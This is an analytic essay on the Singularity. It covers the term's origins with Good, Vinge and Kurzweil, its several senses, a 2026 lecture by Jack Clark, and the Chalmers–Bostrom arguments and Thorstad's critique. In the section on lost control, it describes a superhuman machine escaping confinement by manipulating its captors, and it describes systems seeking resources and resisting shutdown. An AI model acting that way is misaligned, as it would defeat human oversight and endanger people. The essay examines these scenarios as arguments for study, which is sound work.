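# Why the Singularity is disputed as a point of lost control, and how it differs from gradual societal harm

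## What do people mean by "the Singularity"?

The Singularity is a predicted moment when self-improving computers surpass people and human control ends. The idea dates to a statistician's 1965 paper, and the name caught on after a 1993 essay. Both works rest on the same observation about artificial intelligence (AI). Designing computers takes intelligence, so a computer with enough of it could design a better one, which could then do the same.

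People have argued about the Singularity for decades, and they often misunderstand each other because they use the word for at least five different things. Someone can reject one of these ideas and believe another. Even a person who rejects all five, and expects no sudden break of any kind, can think AI is dangerous.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good first set out the argument in talks in October 1962 and January 1963, according to his note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human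 intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

Quotations, such as the one in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, often stop there. Good's sentence went on to add the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". So Good predicted the explosion but left open whether people would stay in charge of it. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine in the twentieth century, and he believed human survival depended on building it early.

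Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, was much less hopeful about control. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Links between person and machine might grow so close that the pair counted as one superhuman mind, or biologists might improve the brain itself.

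Vinge reasoned that minds better than ours, however they arose, would speed up progress, including the creation of still better minds in still less time. He compared this to an earlier leap: animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. The next step would be just as large, "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He thought Good's machine would no more be a tool of humankind than humans are tools of rabbits. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen in the weeks after the event. He also described a world without the Singularity, in which nobody manages to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, performance curves level off, and people enjoy a golden age that is also the end of progress.

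The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea and loosened its meaning. His 2005 best-seller, *The Singularity Is Near*, describes a "future period" rather than a single event, a time when "the pace of technological change will be so rapid, its impact so deep" that it permanently transforms human life. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reader's review on the forum LessWrong, found this vaguer than the older meaning, the arrival of machine superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task). Kurzweil did give specific dates, however. He expected computers to pass the Turing test by 2029, holding a conversation that people cannot tell from a human one, and he expected the Singularity in 2045.

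Kurzweil's Singularity is also a merger of humans with their machines. A publisher's summary of an excerpt from his *The Singularity is Near* (2005) already names the merging of biological and machine intelligence as a core feature, with most "human" intelligence becoming non-biological. *Three AI Futures*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, therefore overstates the change when it says that Kurzweil first had superintelligent machines replace humanity, then introduced the merger in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) to make the idea more appealing. At most, Kurzweil changed his emphasis, because the 2024 book still predicts an intelligence explosion. The New Republic's *The Prophet* quotes it on how "cutting humans out of the loop" of AI development will bring "stunning rates of progress".

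The merger matters for the question of control because people who have become part of the superhuman mind have not obviously lost control to anything, while people who stay outside it may have. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be a safer path than AI, but he ended up unsure. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that it would create "a rather sinister elite".

### Five senses of the word

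The word comes from mathematics, and some people use it to mean a finite time at which a quantity in a model grows without limit. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line. Ordinary exponential growth doesn't do this. A quantity that doubles every two years becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date. To become infinite by a finite date, it would have to double at shorter and shorter intervals. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, found this pattern in Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress would double in fourteen years, then again in seven, and so on. If each interval is half the one before, the sum 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … comes to 28, so infinitely many doublings fit into 28 years. Bess offered this as a sign that the reasoning, taken literally, ends in absurdity.

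Kurzweil did not mean that growth would literally become infinite. The first chapter of *Singularity is Near* describes growth so steep that it will "appear essentially vertical", which refers to how the curve looks. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) told a critic that the metaphor refers "not to a point of infinity" but to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see.

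That gives a different sense of the term, a horizon past which prediction fails. Vinge also used this sense, reporting that science fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something unknowable within a short time. Such a horizon marks the limit of what forecasters can predict. What lies beyond it could be good or bad, and might not even arrive quickly.

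Philosophers tend to mean the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so strongly that it far surpasses human ability in a short time. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, remarked that this explosion "is now often known as the 'singularity'" and traced the idea to Good's paper. He and, later, Nick Bostrom turned Good's few sentences into full arguments.

In its mildest sense, "the Singularity" means that science in general speeds up so much that people struggle to keep up with the results. A different sense is a moment when human control ends, and the standard example is the runaway Vinge described.

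These ideas don't always appear together. Good described an intelligence explosion that people might survive while remaining in control. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge, who quoted the remark, noted that von Neumann apparently had ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman intellect. *Three AI Futures* warns of an "automation singularity" in which uncaring machines subjugate people without superhuman intellect, because businesses and governments have handed over one process after another.

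The confusion has led some people to give up on the word. *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* is a debate between the futurist George Dvorsky and the novelist Ramez Naam. Naam insisted that a singularity is a "divide-by-zero moment" and that being twice as smart as a human does not let a machine make itself infinitely smart. Dvorsky answered that nobody claims infinity, only a rise to a very high value fairly quickly. They did not disagree about the mathematics, and by the end both wanted more specific terms.

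### Clark's lecture to the IMF

People still use the word despite that advice. On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok, and told economists and officials that the Singularity had begun. In the text, published in the newsletter *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) defined the singularity as a future in which AI drastically speeds up "overall scientific and technical progress", to the point where humans find it hard to keep up. This is the mild sense of the word. Clark quoted Vinge twice in support, on faster progress and on the "new reality" to come, but left out the line between those passages about a runaway beyond any hope of control.

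The lecture's evidence was mostly test results. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, the best score had risen from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7% the week of the lecture. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it had risen from 2% to 94% in about two years. Clark's best example was a test of fifty unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra first scored in the high eighties and disputed some of the answers marked against it. The physicists rechecked their calculations and found subtle errors in several, which brought the model's final score to 49 out of 50.

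These results leave little doubt that AI can solve hard problems set by experts. They are weaker evidence that science as a whole has sped up, because that also depends on laboratories, trials and people able to absorb the findings. Clark himself spoke of "the first signs" of AI working at the frontier of science, and urged governments to build laboratories and robots so that a shortage of them would not hold discovery back. He also cited Anthropic's economic modelling, in which US output reaches $44 trillion by 2030, but only if AI systems can complete a broad range of tasks by themselves and spread quickly through the economy. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026) put current output at just over $30 trillion.

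Clark described loss of control as a future danger. Later in the lecture, he said companies would have to move extremely carefully in letting AI do AI research, "because otherwise we could lose control of the technology". He asked for "unusual and serious rules" and for restraint.

At least one news report used the word differently. *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (Cailian Press), described Clark as warning of a "technological singularity" at which AI develops beyond human control. Further down, it reported his view that AI is still under human control. These two statements contradict each other if the singularity has begun and means the end of control, but not if the word is used in Clark's own sense.

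### Speed and feedback

In arguments about the Singularity, takeoff speed is the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability, or from transforming the economy, to far beyond it. A discontinuity is a jump well above what the earlier trend would have predicted. A takeoff can be very fast without any discontinuity. If some measure of AI ability has doubled every month for years and continues to do so, it will grow 4,096-fold in the next twelve months, as the earlier trend would have predicted.

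Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, surveyed how people use the term. They found that everyone means some feedback from what models can do to how fast models improve, but people disagree about what else the term requires. Some, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply it to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Clark and a colleague, Favaro, require the process to be fully autonomous.

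Whether recursive self-improvement has already happened depends on which sense is meant. Clark told the IMF audience that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. If AI tools account for that increase and the code is used to build better AI, it is recursive self-improvement in the loose sense. Recursive self-improvement in the strict sense was still a forecast. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gave a chance of 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. The economist Anton Korinek, in slides on the Bank of England's website, instead uses "recursive self-improvement" for a "tipping point beyond which accelerating progress may occur", with the singularity among the things that may soon follow.

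The METR researchers abandoned the phrase as a technical term and asked how strong the feedback is. That is the better question, and an advantage of the loose definition is that it leaves this question open. Much of the answer depends on generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes, and on diminishing returns, which means that each further step of progress tends to require more research effort than the last. Naam's example of diminishing returns was drug development, where progress has slowed even as computers have improved.

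### Three claims about lost control

As a prediction that people will lose control, the Singularity is really three claims in a row:

1. AI will improve itself at a runaway pace.
2. The runaway will open a vast gap between AI and people.
3. The gap will end human control.

Each can fail without the others. An acceleration might start but die out for lack of data, computing power or experiments before a vast gap opened. The METR researchers examined these bottlenecks, did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and concluded that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

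People might also keep control even if the gap opens. Good allowed for this with his docile machine. Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, proposed physically confining superhuman devices or binding them with rules, and examining their results before using them. Vinge argued that confinement would fail because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its captors would sooner or later offer them "helpful advice" that also let it escape. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the rivals. The argument about competition is stronger because it doesn't depend on guessing the psychology of a superhuman mind, but it assumes that competitors cannot agree on limits or enforce them.

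People could also lose control of AI without any runaway. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or steer AI systems, whether this happens quickly or slowly. In the slow version, called gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the people those institutions used to depend on. Gradual societal harm is a broader category that covers damage building up through ordinary use of AI, such as lost work, concentrated wealth or a corrupted flow of information. It can be severe even while people can still switch the systems off. Naam doubted that machines would improve themselves explosively, but still thought people had to worry about technology running out of control, and pointed to the spam, malware and high-frequency trading of the day.

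## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion go through?

The most careful arguments for an intelligence explosion come from Chalmers and Bostrom. Chalmers's 2010 paper breaks Good's reasoning into premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* adds an account of how fast the improvement would happen and why people would eventually lose control. The philosopher David Thorstad responds to both in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), arguing that the growth they describe is improbable. His criticisms seriously weaken their arguments but give less reason to think the conclusion is false.

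### Chalmers's three premises

In his paper, Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

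It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other such systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so his conclusion is compatible with a rise in intelligence that takes several human generations. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would produce such a rise anyway. Chalmers replied that scores rising three points a decade would add only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human.

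Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should produce it much faster. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, so he and Chalmers disagree about later steps in the argument.

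The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of building AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't clearly extendible either, because a more faithful copy of an ordinary brain would be no more intelligent. Machine learning is a better candidate, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Today's leading AI systems are built this way, which supports Chalmers's premise. A critic could still argue that human intelligence is near the highest possible, or near the highest that humans can build. Chalmers found neither idea very plausible, and it would be an odd coincidence if evolution had produced intelligence just below the limit.

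The third premise is the explosion itself. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its maker. If it is also 10% better at designing AI, it can build a successor 10% more intelligent again, and so on. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. At 10% a round, 49 rounds multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. But if each gain is half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point, however many rounds follow.

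Chalmers needed the thesis to hold for a good while, but not forever or for every kind of system. A hundred rounds within one family of designs would be plenty. He knew this requirement was the weak spot, and he said he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 responses to his paper concentrated on it, since he suspected that the success of his argument might depend largely on this question.

A teacher in one of his audiences suggested a good test of it. A superteacher would be better than anyone at teaching, including at teaching teachers, so each generation of teachers should surpass the last in a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects that to happen. Being 10% better at teaching probably does not make your pupils 10% better at teaching, and the human brain limits what any pupil can absorb. Defenders of the intelligence explosion have to explain why designing AI is different. They can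 say that an AI designer can change the machine doing the learning, while a teacher has to work with the brains pupils already have. That difference is real, but it doesn't establish that the gains stay proportionate.

Some critics deny that "intelligence" is a single quantity. Chalmers answered that the argument doesn't need the word. It requires some ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming skill, and some link between that ability and others that people care about, such as doing science or waging war. This version is easier to defend, but it can fail in a new way, because programming skill might explode while abilities that depend on something else lag behind. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the AI systems themselves, might not want to build the next generation.

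### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom measured takeoff from a machine roughly as capable as one person to one vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. He called it fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. His formula for the speed is:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much effort the next gain takes. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to this chapter of the book, points out that the formula is true by definition. The argument therefore depends on Bostrom's reasons for expecting a lot of effort and little resistance.

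Bostrom expected effort to grow in two phases. At first, people put money and talent into a machine that looks promising. After a point he calls the crossover, most of the effort to improve the system comes from the system itself, so each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next one. Growth is then exponential if resistance to improvement stays constant, and faster if resistance falls as the system gets smarter. In his illustration, a system has been doubling in ability every eighteen months under human effort. After the crossover, its next doubling takes 7.5 months, and it has grown a thousandfold just before month eighteen, when the curve goes to infinity. He added that physical limits would break the pattern before then.

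Bostrom thought the first machine to reach human level might meet little resistance to further improvement, with large gains still easy to make. If a single missing insight had been holding it back, finding that insight could take it well past human level. A system that read with a ten-year-old's understanding, but at a computer's speed, could master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Its owners could also buy more hardware. Bostrom concluded that a slow takeoff was possible, but less likely than a fast or moderate one.

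The reading-group guide reconstructed this argument in ten steps, and its author doubted that it held up. The most controversial step, in the author's view, was the claim that rapid progress before the crossover either turns explosive by itself or means that the crossover is near. The guide uses Google as an example of the problem. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, its staff would work faster too, because they use it. But they might spend only 0.5% of their working time on searches, so the company would gain about 0.05%, and an organisation can therefore depend on its own product every day and still be very far from the crossover.

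A comment below the guide raised a different objection, asking why a machine that could read at enormous speed would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. The development of language models supports this objection. Developers trained them on vast amounts of online text while they were still far below human level at most things, so most of the easy gain from reading came early. The case is less clear for hardware. Bostrom admitted that if the first human-level system already needed expensive supercomputers, nobody could cheaply scale it up a thousandfold. But the computers that a company assembles to train a model can then run a great many copies of it.

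### From superior intelligence to lost control

A machine far more intelligent than people would not automatically escape their control. Bostrom's argument for how control could be lost begins with the possibility that one project gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. Whether that happens depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the usual gap between competitors. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the Cold War superpowers considered strategically important, such as the fission bomb and the satellite, and found gaps of one month to five years. A takeoff lasting days would be over before a second project began its own, but in one lasting decades, many projects would advance together.

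The cases in between are less obvious. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to superintelligence, and the leading project is six months ahead. The two takeoffs overlap, but the leader reaches superintelligence at month twelve, while its rival reaches only the crossover at month fifteen. Because progress speeds up during a takeoff, a modest head start leaves the leader far more capable than its rival.

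Bostrom held that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a very capable system might pursue almost anything. He also held that most goals give a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, lists these two theses with a third, that a superintelligence would have the means to bring all the Earth's resources, "including humans", under its control. The final claim is that in a fast takeoff the outcome depends entirely on preparations people made beforehand, because by the time anyone noticed a mistake in the system's goals, it would be too late to correct it.

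The claim about a decisive lead depends most on speed. If AI improves slowly, rivals can keep up and governments have time to step in. Chalmers noted that other advanced AI systems might also restrain one that was trying to build ever more powerful successors, provided it was not the first to arrive. The claim about goals does not depend on speed. A system can have the wrong goals however long it takes to build, though a slower process gives people more opportunity to find out. People could also lose the second chance without rapid improvement. A fault might stay hidden until the system was already powerful, or people might come to depend on the system so heavily that turning it off would do too much harm.

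An argument for catastrophe does not need an intelligence explosion, but Thorstad points out that without one, its defenders have more to prove. They must explain how a system could come to dominate despite its rivals and what people learn along the way. They must also show how ordinary powers such as hacking, money and persuasion could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Thorstad observes that even deliberately setting off every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that. It is reasonable to ask this much of anyone who predicts extinction, but predicting loss of control requires less proof, because it does not require a single dominant system and need not kill anyone.

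### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad argues against the strong hypothesis that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate, for a sustained period, until it is orders of magnitude beyond the human level and human history has changed fundamentally. He stresses how much growth this requires. A thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years even if intelligence doubled every two years.

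He insists on the word "sustained" because rapid growth often tails off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model wrongly projected that it would become infinite in 2026. United Nations forecasters instead expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

In a comment on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, one reader objected that a few days of explosion would be enough, because what matters is that humans stop being the smartest agents around. The reader is right that an explosion need not last long. If ability doubled every week, it would increase about a thousandfold in ten weeks. But Thorstad's requirement makes sense if "sustained" refers to the number of doublings instead of the number of years, because a process that stops after one or two doublings leaves no vast gap.

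Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He argues that sustained growth of this kind is so unusual that we should think it very unlikely until its advocates give many excellent reasons to believe it. One reply draws on economic history. In 2020 the researcher David Roodman published a model in which the world economy grows faster than exponentially over the very long run. Another commenter under *Summary* argued that if this is the historical pattern, it isn't extraordinary to expect it to roughly continue, and a large rise in machine intelligence would be an unsurprising part of it.

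Defenders of Thorstad's view reply that growth has sped up in a series of shifts rather than continuously, and that a booming economy would not prove that machines had become vastly more intelligent than people. The population example also counts against relying on the long-run curve, because population growth stopped following it. But the usual explanation for that break supports the case for an explosion. For most of history, more people produced more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. The loop stopped when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restart it, because a richer economy could build more AI workers. So the long-run record doesn't show that an explosion is coming, but it makes the idea less outlandish than Thorstad suggests.

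His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. His best example is computer chips, whose capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind each doubling grew eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the problems are harder no matter who works on them. Even a small increase in difficulty at each round of improvement becomes large over many rounds.

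Discoveries get harder to make, but this does not rule out runaway growth, because the number of researchers can also rise. In a 2023 review of arguments about explosive economic growth, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu showed that standard economic models can produce faster-than-exponential growth even with steeply diminishing returns to research. This requires that AI can do most economically useful work and that the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. They also gave reasons why such growth might not happen, including regulation and the fact that electricity and computers did not speed up growth dramatically.

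Thorstad's own chip figures illustrate why diminishing returns alone do not stop the acceleration. There were roughly 21 doublings over those 43 years, so an eighteenfold rise in effort means that each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. If each doubling in chip capacity also doubled the number of AI researchers working on chips, the workforce would grow much faster than the research required, and each doubling would take a little over half as long as the last. This assumes that AI can do the entire job, that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and that nobody has to wait years for a new factory. Those are big assumptions, but they concern bottlenecks rather than diminishing returns.

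The third reason is bottlenecks. If you speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad thinks some part of the loop will resist improvement, either because the best algorithms are already close to optimal or because people still have to mine materials, build factories and generate power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a version of this worry specific to AI research, in which sceptics believe that extra thinking cannot make up for a shortage of computing power because researchers eventually have to test their ideas in large experiments. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, adds that checking whether each new system is better takes more and more resources.

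This looks like the strongest of the five reasons, and also the hardest to turn into a forecast, because the forecast depends on how tight the bottleneck is. A tenfold limit on the speedup would rule out an explosion in Bostrom's sense, but would still allow AI research to make ten years of progress in one.

The fourth reason is physical limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, chips overheat if too much energy flows through them, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. These limits make a literal mathematical singularity impossible in practice. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out that, even in theory, a singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total while the gains add up to an infinite one. But Chalmers and Bostrom both accepted that physics sets limits, and claimed that these lie far above human intelligence.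 Growth that stopped at a thousand times the human level would still obey the laws of physics, and Thorstad does not estimate where the limits are.

### Thirty-three million times more intelligent?

Thorstad's fifth reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence rose in step with hardware, he says, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, which many readers will find implausible. He also cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear improvements in performance. If that holds generally, even exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

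The comparison works well against anyone who infers growth in intelligence directly from growth in computing power. It is less convincing as a general law, because the result depends on the scale used. In chess, for example, a lead of 400 Elo points means that the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores, and each further 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Chalmers had already noticed that if the argument for an explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it. Thorstad reasonably asks advocates to name a measure that grows exponentially and to explain why it matters, but he has to defend his own linear measures in the same way.

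One way out is to count the work that AI can do instead of measuring its intelligence. With 33 million times the computing power, you can run 33 million times as many copies of the same program. If the program is a competent researcher, the copies form an enormous research workforce, even though none is cleverer than the first. A commenter under *Summary* argued that this would have much of the effect expected of an intelligence explosion, since for practical purposes it might be enough if AI supplied orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than people do. Chalmers had made a similar point about speed and numbers, imagining a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, achieved in five years.

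The example is a slightly poor choice because most of the roughly 130,000 people the project employed at its peak were construction workers or building operators, as Bostrom's book mentions. Faster physicists would have helped, but people would still have had to build the plants. A million copies of a researcher may also repeat each other's ideas and have to wait for the same experiments. Large quantities of AI labour are the best answer to Thorstad's fifth reason, but they are still subject to his third.

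### Turing and the easy gains

Thorstad also examines the arguments in favor. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with one piece of evidence, which Thorstad calls the observational argument. Chalmers wrote that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, but that it was the difference between "a computer and nothing of importance". Small gains in ability may therefore lead to large gains in what the designer can build.

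Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that gains will stay proportionate over many rounds. He also says that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. It also isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, so they are a poor example of one designer creating another.

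Thorstad has the stronger argument here. The proportionality thesis might still be true, but Chalmers's example gives very little reason to believe it. A few successful rounds of self-improvement wouldn't settle the matter either. *What Improves, Who Drives It* warns that gains over a limited number of generations do not imply sustained acceleration. If each round improves ability by 10%, ten rounds multiply it by about 2.6 and a hundred rounds by nearly 14,000, but the first few rounds would look identical in both cases.

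Thorstad argues that some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low resistance describe plausible improvements that would probably run out. The first emulated brain could be improved quickly, for example, but Bostrom himself expected diminishing returns after that. A machine could absorb the Library of Congress, but humanity collectively has that knowledge already, and it "has only taken us so far". More hardware would help, within the limits already described. Other reasons only restate the hope of rapid improvement. One brilliant insight could produce superintelligence, or a system could begin improving itself rapidly once its general reasoning was good enough, but Bostrom gave no evidence that either was likely.

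The last criticism is the most damaging. To get his eighteen-month explosion, Bostrom assumed that resistance falls as a system becomes more intelligent. He justified this by supposing that roughly constant effort had doubled ability every eighteen months, in line with past hardware and software trends. But effort rose eighteenfold, as the chip figures show, so resistance was increasing. Thorstad adds that intelligence did not double along with hardware. He says that with the corrected history, Bostrom's model doesn't even produce exponential growth.

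That last step goes a bit too far, because it assumes that design effort grows only in proportion to the system's intelligence. If effort also grows because more copies are running at higher speeds, Bostrom's formula can still give accelerating growth as resistance rises. Bostrom also presented the eighteen-month curve as an illustration. He claimed only that feedback after the crossover tends to make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. That claim is much easier to defend, but it falls far short of showing that the takeoff would probably be over within a few years.

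### Who has to prove what

Thorstad is right to put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. Bostrom conceded that a change of this size at this speed has no precedent "outside myth and religion", and that the agricultural and industrial revolutions took decades at the very least. Claiming that such a change is likely therefore requires a strong argument, and Bostrom's is not strong enough. Chalmers made the weaker claim that there is a reasonable initial case for an explosion if nothing prevents it, but even this rests on a thesis for which he had almost no evidence.

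But Thorstad also claims that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", and his five reasons don't show that. Four of them are reasons to expect growth to slow down or to be weaker than it looks, and none of those shows when it would stop. The fifth, the demand for extraordinary evidence, works only if the hypothesis is very improbable to begin with, which depends on how it is stated. Sustained growth until machines are as far beyond us as we are beyond mice does sound wildly improbable. The idea that automated researchers might compress a few decades of AI progress into a few years is much less strange, and an advance of that size might already be enough to threaten human control. Thorstad himself separates the hypothesis he rejects from weaker economic claims, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously.

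Chalmers divided the burden of proof more evenly. He held that opponents should say exactly where the argument breaks down, and supporters should show that nothing will get in the way. Since Thorstad's paper, opponents have largely done their share by pointing to the proportionality thesis, the rising difficulty of research and bottlenecks. Philosophical argument can't settle the remaining questions, which require measuring whether the research effort that AI supplies will grow faster than the problems get harder, and how much of that effort will be delayed by the need for computers, factories and experiments.

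Deciding to prepare for an intelligence explosion also requires less proof than predicting one. Chalmers thought even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, while thousands thought about the internet and millions about the environment.

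## Which of the computer scientists' doubts have held up?

Between 2009 and 2017, several computer scientists rejected the Singularity on more practical grounds than Thorstad's. They described what the AI of their day could not do and concluded that superintelligence was remote or impossible. Their arguments rested largely on factual premises, and later events have tested most of these. Some proved wrong within a few years, but others have held up and now make up much of the case against an intelligence explosion.

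### The sceptics

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up a panel in 2008 to consider the long-term effects of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of modifying genes.

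*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The chairs saw none of the urgency of 1975, because AI had progressed fairly smoothly and its researchers found the pace a little disappointing. The panel still wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

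The interim report gave few arguments for its scepticism. About five years later, Selman wrote in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear after more than fifty years of attempts.

Other sceptics argued in more detail. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in 2011, and *Existential risk from AI* reproduces its main passages. In *AI Dangers* (2017), Dubhashi and Lappin called the arguments for a singularity "at best, suspect". François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion cannot happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent defender of the idea, quoted and answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence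 explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

### Learning needs labelled data

In supervised learning, people label each training example with the right answer, such as the word "cat" for a photograph of a cat. Dubhashi and Lappin observed that almost all recent advances had come from this method, although most of the world's data has no labels. They considered learning without labels a major unsolved problem.

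The premise that AI needs labeled data to learn has failed. Later in 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and within three days became far better than any person. Language models then learned from ordinary text by predicting the next word, so the text supplied the answers. Developers still use human ratings and expert examples to refine these models, but most of the learning no longer depends on labels.

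A result from November 2026 shows how far AI has moved beyond copying answers that people supply. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859, so nobody could have labelled the right answer in advance. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

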